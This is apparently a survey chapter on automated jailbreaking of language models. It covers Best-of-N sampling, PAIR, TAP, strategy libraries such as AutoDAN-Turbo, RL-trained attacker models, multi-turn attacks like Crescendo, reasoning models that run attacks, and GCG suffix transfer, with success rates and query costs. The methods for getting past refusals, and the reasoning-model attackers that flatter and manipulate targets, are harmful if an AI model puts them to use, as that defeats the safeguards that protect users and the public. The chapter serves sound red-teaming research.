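In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) start from a plain request and randomly shuffle letters, change capitals and alter characters, while keeping the text intelligible. They send the result to the model and have GPT-4o judge the reply. If the attempt fails, they make new random changes to the original request. They stop at the first success or after $N$ attempts, with $N$ set to 10,000 in the main experiments on text. The method doesn't need the model's probabilities or use the results of earlier attempts.

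On 159 requests from HarmBench, success rates rose steadily with the number of attempts:

| Model | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 66% | 85% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 74% | 89% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 63% | 78% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% | 30% | 50% |

A single unaltered request succeeded 0.6% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and never on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The researchers checked every apparent success by hand, because even a rare judging error is likely to occur at least once over thousands of attempts.

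Part of the effect comes from chance in the model's replies. Chat systems normally choose each token at random according to its probability, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. But repeating the same request is much less effective than varying it. With 500 attempts on three models, altered requests succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often as unaltered ones. Setting the temperature to zero, which removes nearly all the randomness, lowered success rates for text by 0.7 to 27.7 percentage points, so the altered inputs supply much of the variation themselves.

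When Hughes and colleagues sent the successful versions again at normal temperature, they got a harmful reply only about 30% of the time. They also found no clear relationship between the kind of alteration and the content of the request.

Like the other methods, Best-of-N benefits from a better starting prompt. Filling the context with many examples of a model complying succeeded by itself on 6% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Adding those examples to Best-of-N cut the number of attempts needed for a 74% success rate from about 6,000 to 274.

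*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that a large $N$ means something only if the attempts really differ. If the attack always sends the same prompt and the model always gives the same reply, 10,000 attempts are worth no more than one. The paper also gives an exact way to estimate success rates for smaller budgets from stored results. If $k$ of $M$ stored attempts succeeded, the chance that a random selection of $N$ contains a success is

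$$1 - \binom{M-k}{N} \Big/ \binom{M}{N}.$$

With 2 successes in 100 stored attempts, for example, a random selection of 10 contains a success 19% of the time.

### Why the success rate keeps rising

Suppose each attempt on request $i$ succeeds with probability $p_i$, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts is then $1-(1-p_i)^N$, and the expected attack success rate over $R$ requests is

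$$\text{ASR}(N) = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R}\big(1-(1-p_i)^N\big).$$

In this example, half the requests in a test set have a 1% chance of success per attempt and the other half have a 0.01% chance. The last column shows what would happen if every request had the average chance, 0.505%.

| Attempts | Easier half | Harder half | Overall | All requests equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
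| 100 | 63% | 1% | 32% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 10% | 55% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 63% | 82% | 100% |

If all requests were equally difficult, the attack would succeed on almost every one within 1,000 attempts. In the mixed set, it succeeds quickly on the easier half but needs about a hundred times as many attempts on the harder half. The overall success rate therefore rises slowly over a wide range of $N$, even though the attack does not use any information from failed attempts.

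Two groups produce a curve with two steps. With many levels of difficulty, the steps merge into a smooth curve. After $N$ attempts, the requests still unsolved are mostly those with $p_i$ below about $1/N$. If the density of requests with success probability $p$ is close to $c\,p^{b-1}$ for small $p$, the share still unsolved is approximately

$$1-\text{ASR}(N) \approx \int_0^\infty c\,p^{b-1}e^{-pN}\,dp = c\,\Gamma(b)\,N^{-b},$$

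where $\Gamma(b)$, the gamma function, is a constant for a given $b$. This is a power law, in which multiplying the attempts by ten always divides the failures by the same factor. With $b = 0.3$, that factor is two.

Hughes and colleagues fitted a closely related formula,

$$-\log(\text{ASR}) = aN^{-b}.$$

When the success rate is high, the left side is almost equal to the share of failures. On GPT-4o, the left side falls from 0.71 after 100 attempts to 0.30 after 1,000, a factor of 2.4. If it fell by the same factor again, the success rate after 10,000 attempts would be 88.3%, and the measured rate was 88.7%. Across models and types of input, forecasts from the first 1,000 attempts were off by 4.6 percentage points on average. They tended to be too low on the most vulnerable models, partly because the resampling method assumed that any request that had not yet succeeded never would.

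*Escaping Alignment* (2026) accepts that averaging over unequal requests can produce power laws, but disputes that Best-of-N follows a clean one. Other researchers had reported that the curve changes to exponential growth at large $N$, and the paper argues that this is consistent with the limited size of the test sets. Any finite set has a hardest request, and once $N$ is well above $1/p$ for that request, no harder ones remain to slow the curve and the failure rate falls exponentially. In the two-group example, this happens soon after 10,000 attempts. By 100,000, only about 0.002% of requests would remain unsolved.

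The fitted curve therefore describes a particular model and set of requests, and extending it far beyond the data is risky. Hughes and colleagues suggest that Best-of-N may eventually succeed on any request, but 10,000 failures in a row are compatible with any success chance per attempt from zero to about 0.03%.

### Limits in practice

The methods differ greatly in what the attacker must be able to see and in how many queries they take:

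| Method | What the attacker must see | Queries for one request |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | Probability of the first reply token | Up to 10,000 per run, often under 200 with self-transfer |
| AutoDAN | Probability of the target response | 715 seconds on Llama-2 |
| BEAST | Predicted next tokens in the user's message, and probability of the target | 8,775 with $k = 15$ |
| RAILS | Probabilities of the target tokens | About 410,000 to 614,000, plus the final trials |
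| Best-of-N | Text only | Up to 10,000, each with a call to the judge |

Providers can block several of these methods by hiding probabilities. Anthropic didn't reveal them for the Claude models that Andriushchenko and colleagues tested, so the researchers couldn't run random search and had to reuse suffixes from GPT-4. Two earlier attacks stopped working after OpenAI changed a setting they relied on.

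But hiding probabilities doesn't protect a model if another feature makes the search unnecessary. Anthropic's interface let users write the opening of the model's reply. Andriushchenko and colleagues combined this feature with the hand-written prompt and reported success on every request to all the Claude models they tested, using up to 100 attempts per request. However, the judge made frequent errors on Claude 2.1.

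Visible probabilities can also be unreliable. When the researchers sent GPT-4 Turbo the same query 1,000 times, the log-probabilities varied even at temperature zero with a fixed random seed. A random search may therefore keep a useless change that scored high by chance, then reject real improvements that score lower. The search still worked, but less efficiently.

Cost matters most for the hardest requests. Hughes and colleagues put the cost of Best-of-N on GPT-4o at $8.66 for 100 attempts and $866 for 10,000, but don't state whether this covers one request or all 159. The extra attempts raised the success rate from 49% to 89%. On cheaper models, the judge accounted for 95% of the cost.

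Rate limits slow these searches. At 60 queries a minute, 10,000 attempts take nearly three hours, and a 600-iteration RAILS run takes about a week. This is one reason searches of this size are more practical on a model the attacker runs locally.

A provider can also suspend an account that sends thousands of similar harmful requests. The published success rates barely reflect this risk. Andriushchenko and colleagues had credits from OpenAI's programme for researchers and free evaluation access from Anthropic. Hughes and colleagues also had credits from Anthropic. An ordinary customer might lose access long before making 10,000 attempts.

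## Attacker models that rewrite prompts

An attacker model uses the attacked model's reply to write a new prompt in ordinary language, much as a person who reads a refusal can often see which part of the request caused it and reword that part. Random search records a refusal only as a failed attempt. Because an attacker model works from the text of the reply, the attacker needs only black-box access and far fewer queries than a search over tokens.

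### PAIR

Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, introduced PAIR, short for Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement. The attacker model starts with instructions that state the request, suggest a broad approach such as role-playing, and give some examples. PAIR then repeats four steps:

1. **Proposal.** The attacker model writes a short assessment of its earlier attempts and a new prompt.
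2. **Response.** The attacked model answers the new prompt without seeing the earlier ones.
3. **Score.** A judge rates the answer.
4. **Revision.** If the attempt failed, PAIR adds the prompt, answer and score to the attacker model's conversation and returns to the first step.

Suppose an operator has told a cooking assistant not to recommend wine. The attacker model sends a prompt asking which wine goes with fish, and the assistant declines to answer. The attacker model writes that the question was too direct, then requests a scene in which a waiter serves the meal. The assistant writes the scene but doesn't name the wine. The next prompt has to request the whole scene again, with the wine named, because the assistant has no memory of the first version.

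In symbols, if $O$ is the request and $C_{t-1}$ contains all earlier prompts, replies and scores, then round $t$ is

$$P_t \sim A(\,\cdot \mid O, C_{t-1}), \qquad R_t \sim T(\,\cdot \mid P_t),$$

where $A$ is the attacker model and $T$ the attacked model. Neither model's weights change. Whatever the attacker model learns is in its conversation and disappears when it moves on to another request.

PAIR runs $N$ such conversations in parallel for at most $K$ rounds each. Chao and colleagues used $N = 30$ and $K = 3$, which allows up to 90 queries. Successes were most likely in the first or second round, and in runs of more than 50 rounds the attacker model tended to get stuck in a loop. The first prompt in each conversation uses no feedback, so much of PAIR's success seems to come from trying many different openings, as it does for Best-of-N.

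With the open model Mixtral as the attacker model, PAIR succeeded on 88% of 100 requests against Vicuna-13B, 73% against Gemini Pro, and about half against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It succeeded on only 4% against Llama-2 and 3% or less against two Claude models. Successful attacks on Vicuna took ten queries on average. PAIR found one in about half a minute, while a GCG run took 1.8 hours.

Chao and colleagues also removed parts of the attacker model's instructions. The success rate on Vicuna fell from 93% to 76% without the examples, and to 87% without the written assessment. But the default setup that scored 93% here scored 88% in the main experiment, so the drop to 87% is hardly larger than the difference between two runs. The choice of approach had a clearer effect, since role-playing instructions alone produced 82 of the 88 successful attacks.

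### Branching and pruning in TAP

Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, identified two weaknesses in PAIR. Its parallel conversations all begin in the same way, so many of the first prompts used nearly identical strategies. Most of the prompts also no longer asked for what the original request had asked for. Their method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), changes the loop as follows:

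1. **Branch.** For each prompt still in play, the attacker model writes $b$ revisions, using the history of that prompt only.
2. **Remove off-topic prompts.** An evaluator model compares each revision with the original request and discards those that ask for something else.
3. **Query and score.** The attacked model answers the remaining prompts, and the evaluator rates each answer from 1 to 10. A score of 10 ends the search.
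4. **Keep the best.** TAP keeps the $w$ prompts with the highest scores and starts the next round.

*Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) describes this as beam search over prompts. PAIR with a single conversation is the special case with one revision per round and no pruning. BEAST also uses beam search, but over tokens.

If every prompt stays on topic and none succeeds, $d$ rounds of TAP send

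$$Q = \sum_{i=0}^{d-1} b \cdot \min(b^i, w)$$

queries to the attacked model. Mehrotra and colleagues set the branching factor $b$ to 4, the width $w$ to 10 and the depth $d$ to 10. The first round sends 4 prompts and the second 16, of which TAP keeps 10. Each of the remaining eight rounds sends 40. The total is 340, slightly below the simpler limit of $w \times b \times d = 400$ that the researchers give.

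If half of all revisions are off-topic, the first four rounds send 2, 4, 8 and 16 queries, and each of the other six sends 20, for a total of 150. The attacker model still writes 300 prompts, and the evaluator checks all 300 and scores the 150 answers. Including the queries, the search takes 900 model calls. Pruning therefore reduces queries to the attacked model, which may lead to charges or account limits, more than it reduces total work.

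Most runs stop much earlier because TAP finds a successful prompt. The table gives results for 50 requests, with Vicuna-13B as the attacker model and GPT-4 as evaluator and judge. The query counts are averages that include failed attacks.

| Attacked model | PAIR | Queries | TAP | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 94% | 14.7 | 98% | 11.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 60.0 | 4% | 66.4 |
| GPT-4 | 60% | 39.6 | 90% | 28.8 |
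| GPT-4 Turbo | 44% | 47.1 | 84% | 22.5 |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 40.3 | 94% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 24% | 55.0 | 60% | 116.2 |

When the researchers rated the replies themselves, without knowing which method had produced them, TAP's lead over PAIR on GPT-4 Turbo shrank from 40 to 18 percentage points. TAP still did better on every model.

Further tests on GPT-4 Turbo show which parts of TAP contribute to this advantage:

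| Version of TAP | Success rate | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 84% | 22.5 |
| No branching, repeated 40 times | 48% | 33.1 |
| No removal of off-topic prompts | 72% | 55.4 |
| Evaluator reports only success or failure | 86% | 23.4 |

Branching has by far the largest effect on the success rate. Removing off-topic prompts more than halves the number of queries, but its effect on the success rate is less certain, because the 12-percentage-point difference is only six of the 50 requests. Mehrotra and colleagues suggest that, without this step, off-topic prompts can displace useful ones from all ten places.

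The last row is more surprising because the success rate did not fall even though the evaluator reported only success or failure. With that feedback, all failed prompts tie and TAP has no basis for choosing which ten to keep, so ranking the prompts seems to have contributed little on this model. One likely reason is that many runs end before the ranking matters. If no prompts are off-topic, the first two rounds send 20 queries, close to the average for a whole run. The attacker model can also learn from the text of a reply, which usually contains more information than its score.

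### Lists and libraries of strategies

PAIR and TAP start from scratch with each request. An alternative is to give the attacker model a list of strategies that people have identified. PAP, a 2024 method by Zeng and colleagues, uses a taxonomy of 40 persuasion techniques, including logical appeals and appeals to authority. A language model rewrites the request using each technique. The method needs no feedback from the attacked model, and it doesn't use failed attempts to improve later ones.

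The success rate depends on the number of attempts. In one comparison on eight models, a version of PAP limited to five techniques averaged 11%, compared with 26% for TAP. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) tested a different set of six models and gave each method 80 queries per request. PAP then averaged 52% and TAP 46%.

*AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) compiles its own list of attack strategies. Despite its name, it doesn't use AutoDAN's genetic search. An attacker model makes many attempts, a scorer model rates the replies, and a log stores the results. A summariser model then compares an attempt $i$ with a higher-scoring attempt $j$ and describes what the prompt in $j$ did differently. The method stores this description as a strategy, together with the gain in score, $S_j - S_i$.

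It also stores a vector that represents the meaning of the weaker reply, $R_i$, as the search key. When a later attack gets a similar reply, the method finds the $2k$ closest stored replies and, from their strategies, retrieves the $k$ with the largest gains. For example, if the cooking assistant says that it can only discuss food, the method looks for strategies that worked after similar replies.

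The attacker model uses a strategy directly if its gain is above 5, and combines several strategies if their gains are between 2 and 5. If no gain reaches 2, the attacker model is instructed to avoid these strategies and try something new. A strategy's description is only the summariser's explanation of why a score rose, and the rise may have been due to chance. Storing the gain gives some protection against bad explanations, but one lucky comparison can still produce a large gain.

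AutoDAN-Turbo averaged 58% on the eight models. The next-best method, Rainbow Teaming, which uses eight predefined strategies, averaged 33%, ahead of TAP. AutoDAN-Turbo's successful attacks took 6.7 queries on average, compared with about 52 for PAIR and TAP, but this count leaves out the attempts used to build its library. After an initial phase on 50 requests, it ran five rounds on 400 others, with up to 150 attempts per request in each round, or at most 300,000 attempts. Since each successful attack saves about 46 queries, offsetting those attempts could take more than 6,500 successes.

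The 400 practice requests were also the test requests, so Liu and colleagues tried the finished library on requests from other datasets. Success rates fell by less than four percentage points, which means memorised solutions to particular requests can't explain most of the result.

In another experiment, using the existing strategies well mattered more than finding additional ones. The researchers built a library of 21 strategies with Llama-2-7B, then kept it fixed and used it to attack Llama-3-70B. The attack succeeded on 41% of requests with Llama-2-7B as the attacker model and 59% with Llama-3-70B as the attacker. Letting the stronger attacker add 12 strategies of its own raised the rate only to 61%.

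People can also add strategies by hand. When the researchers added seven strategies from published papers after the method had stopped finding new ones, the success rate on GPT-4 Turbo rose from 88.5% to 93.4%. Adding them at the start raised it only to 90.2%.

### Training the attacker model

Training stores experience in the attacker model's weights instead of in a text library. Two systems from 2024, AmpleGCG and AdvPrompter, train a language model to imitate a search over suffixes. AmpleGCG uses successful suffixes from GCG as training examples, so the attacked model provides feedback while researchers collect those examples. The trained model can then write suffixes for a new request without repeating the search.

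Training a generator makes sense when there are many requests. At 256,000 evaluations per GCG run, 100 training requests take 25.6 million evaluations. An attacker with 10,000 requests would need about 2.6 billion to run GCG on each one, but could train a generator once and sample a few suffixes per request. This reduces the number of evaluations but doesn't necessarily raise the success rate. In Luo and Han's test, with 15 attempts per request, AmpleGCG averaged 44% and GCG 50%.

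Reinforcement learning removes the need for example attacks. Let $\pi_\theta(P \mid O)$ be the probability that an attacker model with weights $\theta$ writes prompt $P$ for request $O$, and let $S(R, O)$ be the judge's score for the reply $R$. Training tries to maximise the average score,

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{P \sim \pi_\theta,\; R \sim T(\cdot \mid P)}\big[S(R, O)\big],$$

by following the gradient

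$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[S(R, O)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(P \mid O)\big].$$

This is the REINFORCE formula that Geisler and colleagues used to search for a single prompt, but here it updates the attacker model's weights so that the model becomes more likely to write high-scoring prompts. The attacked model only has to return text.

*Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024, since updated to include later work) describes "investigator agents" trained this way. The agents found readable strategies such as repetition and continuation, and even those with one billion parameters succeeded against much larger models. A small attacker model may be enough because it only has to find prompts that work, not produce the harmful answer itself.

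As in Geisler and colleagues' attack, the gradient contains little information at first, when nearly every reply is a refusal. To measure what training adds, researchers need to test the attacker model before and after training with the same number of attempts. They also need to report the queries used in training, or the trained model will seem to have needed fewer queries than it did.

### Conversations over several turns

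The methods so far send each prompt in a new conversation. In a multi-turn attack, the attacked model sees the earlier messages and its own replies:

$$R_t \sim T(\,\cdot \mid P_1, R_1, \dots, P_{t-1}, R_{t-1}, P_t).$$

When an attack runs over several turns, each reply becomes part of the context for the next one, which gives the attacker another way to influence the model. An attacker who wants a cooking assistant to recommend a wine could start with a fish recipe, move on to the region it comes from, and then ask what people there drink with it.

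The best-known attack of this kind is Crescendo, which Russinovich and colleagues introduced in 2024. It begins with harmless messages and gradually steers the conversation towards the forbidden topic. Hong and colleagues distinguish this escalation from attacks that split the request across several messages, each of which looks harmless by itself. A check that examines one message at a time may miss both kinds of attack.

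Crescendo uses the attacked model's latest reply as feedback. The attacker builds up a useful conversation but loses that progress when the conversation ends. *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists Crescendo as requiring access only to the attacked model. Later multi-turn attacks in the survey, such as ActorBreaker and Tempest, use another language model to write the messages.

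Multi-turn attacks use more computation than their query counts suggest, because the model has to process the whole conversation at each turn. If each message and its reply add 500 tokens, ten separate exchanges contain 5,000 tokens in total. Unless the provider stores earlier computations, a ten-turn conversation requires the model to process 27,500 tokens, with 500 in the first turn, 1,000 in the second, and so on up to 5,000 in the last.

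### Reasoning models that run whole attacks

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, so it can plan a conversation without showing the plan to the attacked model. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (2025, published in *Nature Communications* in 2026), Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver gave four such models a single set of instructions and let each conduct ten-turn conversations with nine other models. The attacker models chose each message based on the conversation so far, without a search tree, library or further training.

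Three judge models rated every reply to 70 harmful requests from 0 to 5, and only a score of 5 counted as a success. The researchers report an overall attack success rate of 97.14%, which means that 68 of the 70 requests drew a reply that scored 5 in at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and attacked model. This rate isn't the chance that a particular attack works. If every pairing succeeded independently just 10% of the time, the same measure would give about 98%.

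Results for individual models vary much more. Among the attackers, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded against at least one of the nine attacked models on 90% of requests, Grok 3 Mini on 87%, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 71% and Qwen3 235B on 13%. Among the attacked models, DeepSeek-V3 gave at least one of the four attackers a reply with the highest score on 90% of requests, GPT-4o on 61%, o4-mini on 34% and Claude 4 Sonnet on 3%. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so these numbers don't describe current systems.

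As a control, Hagendorff and colleagues sent the requests directly. Even DeepSeek-V3, the most vulnerable model on this measure, gave top-scoring replies to only about 4% of them. The attacks clearly did more than plain requests. But the control used a single message, while each attack had ten turns and each attacked model faced four attackers. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of planning from the effects of rewording, conversation history or extra attempts. A fairer test would give an attacker model without reasoning the same instructions and number of turns.

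The researchers also labelled the attacker models' persuasion techniques. The models used flattery or built rapport in 85% of cases, gave an educational or research purpose in 69%, and described a hypothetical situation in 66%. These percentages measure how often the models used each technique, not how well it worked. Most of the techniques already appeared in the instructions, and the models added little of their own.

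### How attacker models fail

Safety training can make a model a worse attacker. In Chao and colleagues' tests on Vicuna, PAIR succeeded on 69% of requests with GPT-3.5 as the attacker model, compared with 78% for the much smaller Vicuna and 88% for Mixtral. They suggest that GPT-3.5's safety training hindered it, although it also had more trouble following the required output format. Hong and colleagues also find that an attack's success rate changes with the model that assists it. A low success rate may therefore be due more to the attacker model than to the model under attack.

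Among the reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 often refused to continue after a successful attack because it recognised the answer as harmful. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to thank the target model and ask nothing further. Grok 3 Mini kept asking for more detail. Qwen3 often revealed its plan to the target, and sometimes confused the roles and tried to prevent the jailbreak.

An attacker model can also drift away from the request. If the cooking assistant won't recommend a wine, a revised prompt may ask for a soup recipe and get a full answer that is useless to the attacker. TAP deletes these off-topic prompts from the conversation. Mehrotra and colleagues considered keeping them so that the attacker model could learn to avoid them, but found that after one off-topic prompt, the next was much more likely to be off-topic too.

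The scorer is another weak point because the search stops once the scorer marks an answer as a success. When Mehrotra and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 as TAP's evaluator, the success rate on GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 4%, as measured by the original GPT-4 judge. The weaker evaluator had accepted useless answers and ended the search after an average of 4.4 queries. If an evaluator wrongly accepts just 1% of failed answers, and its errors are independent, it has about a 60% chance of accepting at least one of 90 failed answers. Storing the prompts that produce these errors in a library, or training an attacker model on them, can make the problem worse by leading the attack to produce more prompts of the same kind.

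Low diversity is harder to measure, because prompts can differ in wording but share a strategy, and may then all fail for the same reason. Xu and colleagues rate PAIR and TAP as highly diverse because each can produce more than 100 variants of a request, but Mehrotra and colleagues found that many of PAIR's first prompts followed nearly identical strategies.

Reinforcement learning can reduce diversity further because it rewards the average result of single attempts. Suppose one strategy always works on six of ten requests and never on the rest, while a second always works on only the other four. If the attacker model can't distinguish the two groups, it gets the highest average score, 0.6, by always using the first strategy. Even with ten attempts per request, it then succeeds on only 60% of requests. Choosing between the strategies with equal probability lowers the average score to 0.5,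 but gives each request a 99.9% chance of at least one success in ten attempts.

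## Transferring attacks from one model to another

In a transfer attack, an attacker runs a gradient search on a surrogate model and uses the result against a commercial model whose weights are private. In 2023, Zou and colleagues reported that this often worked, but later researchers found much weaker transfer.

### One suffix for many requests and models

An ordinary GCG run fits one suffix to one request on one model, so the suffix may depend on quirks of either. To find suffixes that work more widely, Zou and colleagues add up the losses for several requests and several models. If $s$ is the suffix, $q_1, \dots, q_c$ are the requests currently in use and $y_j$ is the target opening for request $q_j$, the search minimises

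$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{c} \log p_m(y_j \mid q_j, s),$$

where $p_m$ is the probability under surrogate $m$. The search runs as follows:

1. It starts with one request, so $c = 1$.
2. It computes a gradient for each active request on each surrogate, limits each gradient to the same maximum size, adds them up and shortlists token swaps. The limit keeps one request with a very steep loss from dominating the sum.
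3. It computes the summed loss of each candidate suffix and keeps the best one.
4. Once the suffix succeeds on every active request, it adds the next request.

Zou and colleagues found that adding requests one at a time worked better than starting with all of them.

Summing the loss over surrogates changes which swaps the search selects. Suppose there are two surrogates. One swap lowers the loss by 1.0 on the first surrogate but raises it by 0.8 on the second, while another lowers it by 0.3 on both. A search on the first surrogate alone would select the first swap. A search on the summed loss would select the second, because it lowers the total by 0.6 instead of 0.2.

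An attacker can add the surrogates' gradients directly only if the surrogates use the same vocabulary, because each entry has to refer to the same token in every gradient. The attacked model can have a different vocabulary, since the attacker sends it ordinary text.

### The 2023 results

Zou and colleagues made three suffixes, each optimised on 25 requests. Two came from searches on Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B, and the third from a search that added two sizes of Guanaco, another open chat model. They tested the suffixes on commercial models, now several generations old, with 388 other requests.

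| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Instruction to begin with agreement | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Better of two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
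| Any of these four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The paper's introduction gives success rates of up to 84% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% for PaLM-2 and 2.1% for Claude. However, the table gives only 46.9% for GPT-4, and another passage gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4. The highest rates come from trying several suffixes. On PaLM-2, with eight sampled answers per prompt, each request had up to 32 chances to succeed. No single short suffix reached 50% on any of these models.

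Still, the suffixes clearly had an effect. PaLM-2 never complied with the plain requests, and on GPT-3.5 even one suffix worked far better than an instruction to begin with agreement. The evidence is weaker for some open models. On Pythia-12B, that instruction alone succeeded almost every time, so the suffix's similar success there is little evidence of transfer.

When the search used all four surrogates, the success rate on black-box models rose for about the first half of the 500 steps and then fell, while the loss on the surrogates levelled off. The search had probably begun to fit features that only the surrogates shared.

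Zou and colleagues suspected that their attacks transferred unusually well to GPT-3.5 because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's answers. In image research, attacks transfer better between a model and a copy trained on its outputs than between independent models. They proposed testing this by making similar copies of Claude and GPT-4. In one of their comparisons, suffixes optimised on LLaMA models fine-tuned on Claude's outputs had the highest average success rate across several black-box models. That average doesn't show whether the suffixes worked better on Claude itself, as the conjecture predicts. Claude's chat interface also seemed to screen inputs before they reached the model, which may have lowered the attacks' success rate on Claude.

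### Weaker transfer in later tests

In *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, Meade, Patel and Reddy tested GCG suffixes on 13 open models and found that the suffixes transferred poorly and inconsistently. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*.

The results differed sharply depending on how developers had trained the models to refuse. Models trained on example refusals through supervised fine-tuning were extremely susceptible, while those trained by preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour better answers over worse ones, were much harder to attack. Meade and colleagues conclude that a model can learn to refuse easily without becoming robust.

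Each search had 24 hours, and two of the three suffixes optimised on Llama-2-13B-Chat failed on that model for every request used in the search. A suffix that doesn't work on its own surrogate can't show much about transfer, so a low transfer rate may mean that the models differ, that the search was too weak, or both.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also reported weak transfer in *Guiding not Forcing*, the paper behind the TransferAttack code. They optimised attacks on 20 HarmBench requests, tested them on 200, and repeated each experiment three times. GCG used 100 adversarial tokens and an opening suited to each surrogate. With Llama-3-8B as the surrogate, the attacks succeeded on 31.5% of requests to Llama-3 itself and on an average of 18.4% across seven other models. Success rates on those seven ranged from 0.3% on Gemma-7B to 46.8% on GPT-3.5.

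The three runs also varied widely. With Llama-2 as the surrogate, the average success rate on GPT-3.5 was 57.3%, with a standard deviation of 19.7 percentage points. A single suffix can therefore be very misleading about how well a method transfers. The successes of 2023 could be misleading for the same reason, since they came from only three searches.

### Does forcing one opening prevent transfer?

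Yang and colleagues argue that the usual token-forcing loss steers GCG away from prompts that would work on several models. GCG only looks for prompts that make the surrogate model produce a particular opening. This may lead it to prompts that succeed on the surrogate but rarely on other models.

Suppose an attacker wants a pirate-style weather report and sets the target "Ahoy, captain, here is the forecast". The surrogate might naturally give a good report that begins "Arr, rain is coming". GCG would still change the suffix until the surrogate used the target words, and some of those changes would exploit quirks of the surrogate without making a pirate-style report more likely from other models.

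Yang and colleagues divide the unnecessary pressure into two parts. If $y$ is the forced opening and $y'$ the opening that the model would naturally use in a successful answer, the response-pattern constraint is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pattern}} = -\log p(y \mid x) + \log p(y' \mid x).$$

The remaining loss, on $y'$, also covers more tokens than necessary. Once the first few tokens commit the model to answering, it rarely matters how the model formats a heading or punctuates a list. The researchers call the pressure to match these later tokens the token-tail constraint.

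Xiao and colleagues' method, GJO, deals with the first constraint by stating the desired opening in the prompt, so the search only has to get the model to follow an explicit instruction. It deals with the second by computing the loss on just the first two target tokens. Two tokens were not enough to guide the search when the optimised text came after the request, so GJO puts that text before the request.

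The loss measurements fit this account. On Llama-3's own answers to harmless requests, the average loss over the first ten tokens was between 0.04 and 0.24. GCG's loss on the forced opening stayed well above that range even after attacks succeeded, while the new method's loss mostly stayed within it.

Yang and colleagues also tested the two changes separately. The table shows the average success rates on the surrogate and on seven other models.

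| Version | Llama-3 (surrogate) | Transfer from Llama-3 | Llama-2 (surrogate) | Transfer from Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 31.5% | 18.4% | 50.8% | 20.5% |
| Shorter loss only | 25.8% | 14.1% | 20.7% | 18.6% |
| Stated opening only | 51.0% | 44.8% | 81.7% | 49.3% |
| Both changes | 85.2% | 50.3% | 77.8% | 49.9% |

Stating the opening in the prompt produced most of the improvement. This change alone accounted for 26.4 of the 31.9 percentage points gained with Llama-3 as the surrogate, and 28.8 of the 29.4 gained with Llama-2. The shorter loss lowered transfer when used alone. Combined with the stated opening, it helped mainly when the attack moved from Llama-3 to a more resistant model. The success rate against Llama-2 rose from 4.7% to 21.0%, while against Qwen2 and Vicuna it stayed at about 88%.

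These results don't establish that removing a constraint improved transfer. Stating the opening makes the target more natural, but it also adds a readable instruction that any chat model can follow. That instruction might transfer well even if the optimised text does not. Separating the two effects would require testing the instruction without the optimised text, which the comparison doesn't do. Zou and colleagues' similar instruction had little effect on the commercial models but almost always worked on Pythia-12B, so how much the instruction contributes probably depends on the attacked model.

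In a later experiment, Xiao and colleagues included the same kind of instruction in every attack, even ordinary GCG. They used the same numbers of HarmBench requests and the same judge as Yang and colleagues. With Llama-2 as the surrogate, GCG succeeded on 72.2% of requests to Qwen2 and 73.8% to Vicuna, compared with 25.3% and 18.7% in Yang and colleagues' tests without it. On GPT-3.5, though, the rate was lower with the instruction, at 43.3% compared with 57.3%. The experiments also used different suffix lengths, so the comparison isn't controlled, but it suggests that much of the transfer to the weaker open models depends on the instruction.

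The success rate of transferred attacks also depends on the test requests. Yang and colleagues tried their Llama-3 attacks on two other collections of requests without optimising them again. The success rate on GPT-3.5 was 85.2% on AIR-Bench 2024 and 10.9% on WildAttack, compared with 72.2% on HarmBench.

### What improves transfer

Researchers use the word "ensemble" for two techniques. The first is optimising one suffix on several surrogates to make it more general. The second is trying several finished suffixes, which gives the attacker more chances even if no individual suffix is better.

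The evidence for using several surrogates is mixed. When Zou and colleagues added Guanaco to the search, the success rate rose from 2.6% to 37.6% on Claude 1 and from 34.3% to 47.4% on GPT-3.5, but fell from 34.5% to 29.1% on GPT-4. They ran only one search with Guanaco, and Yang and colleagues' repeated runs differed by more than ten percentage points on some models, so only the change on Claude 1 is large enough to be persuasive.

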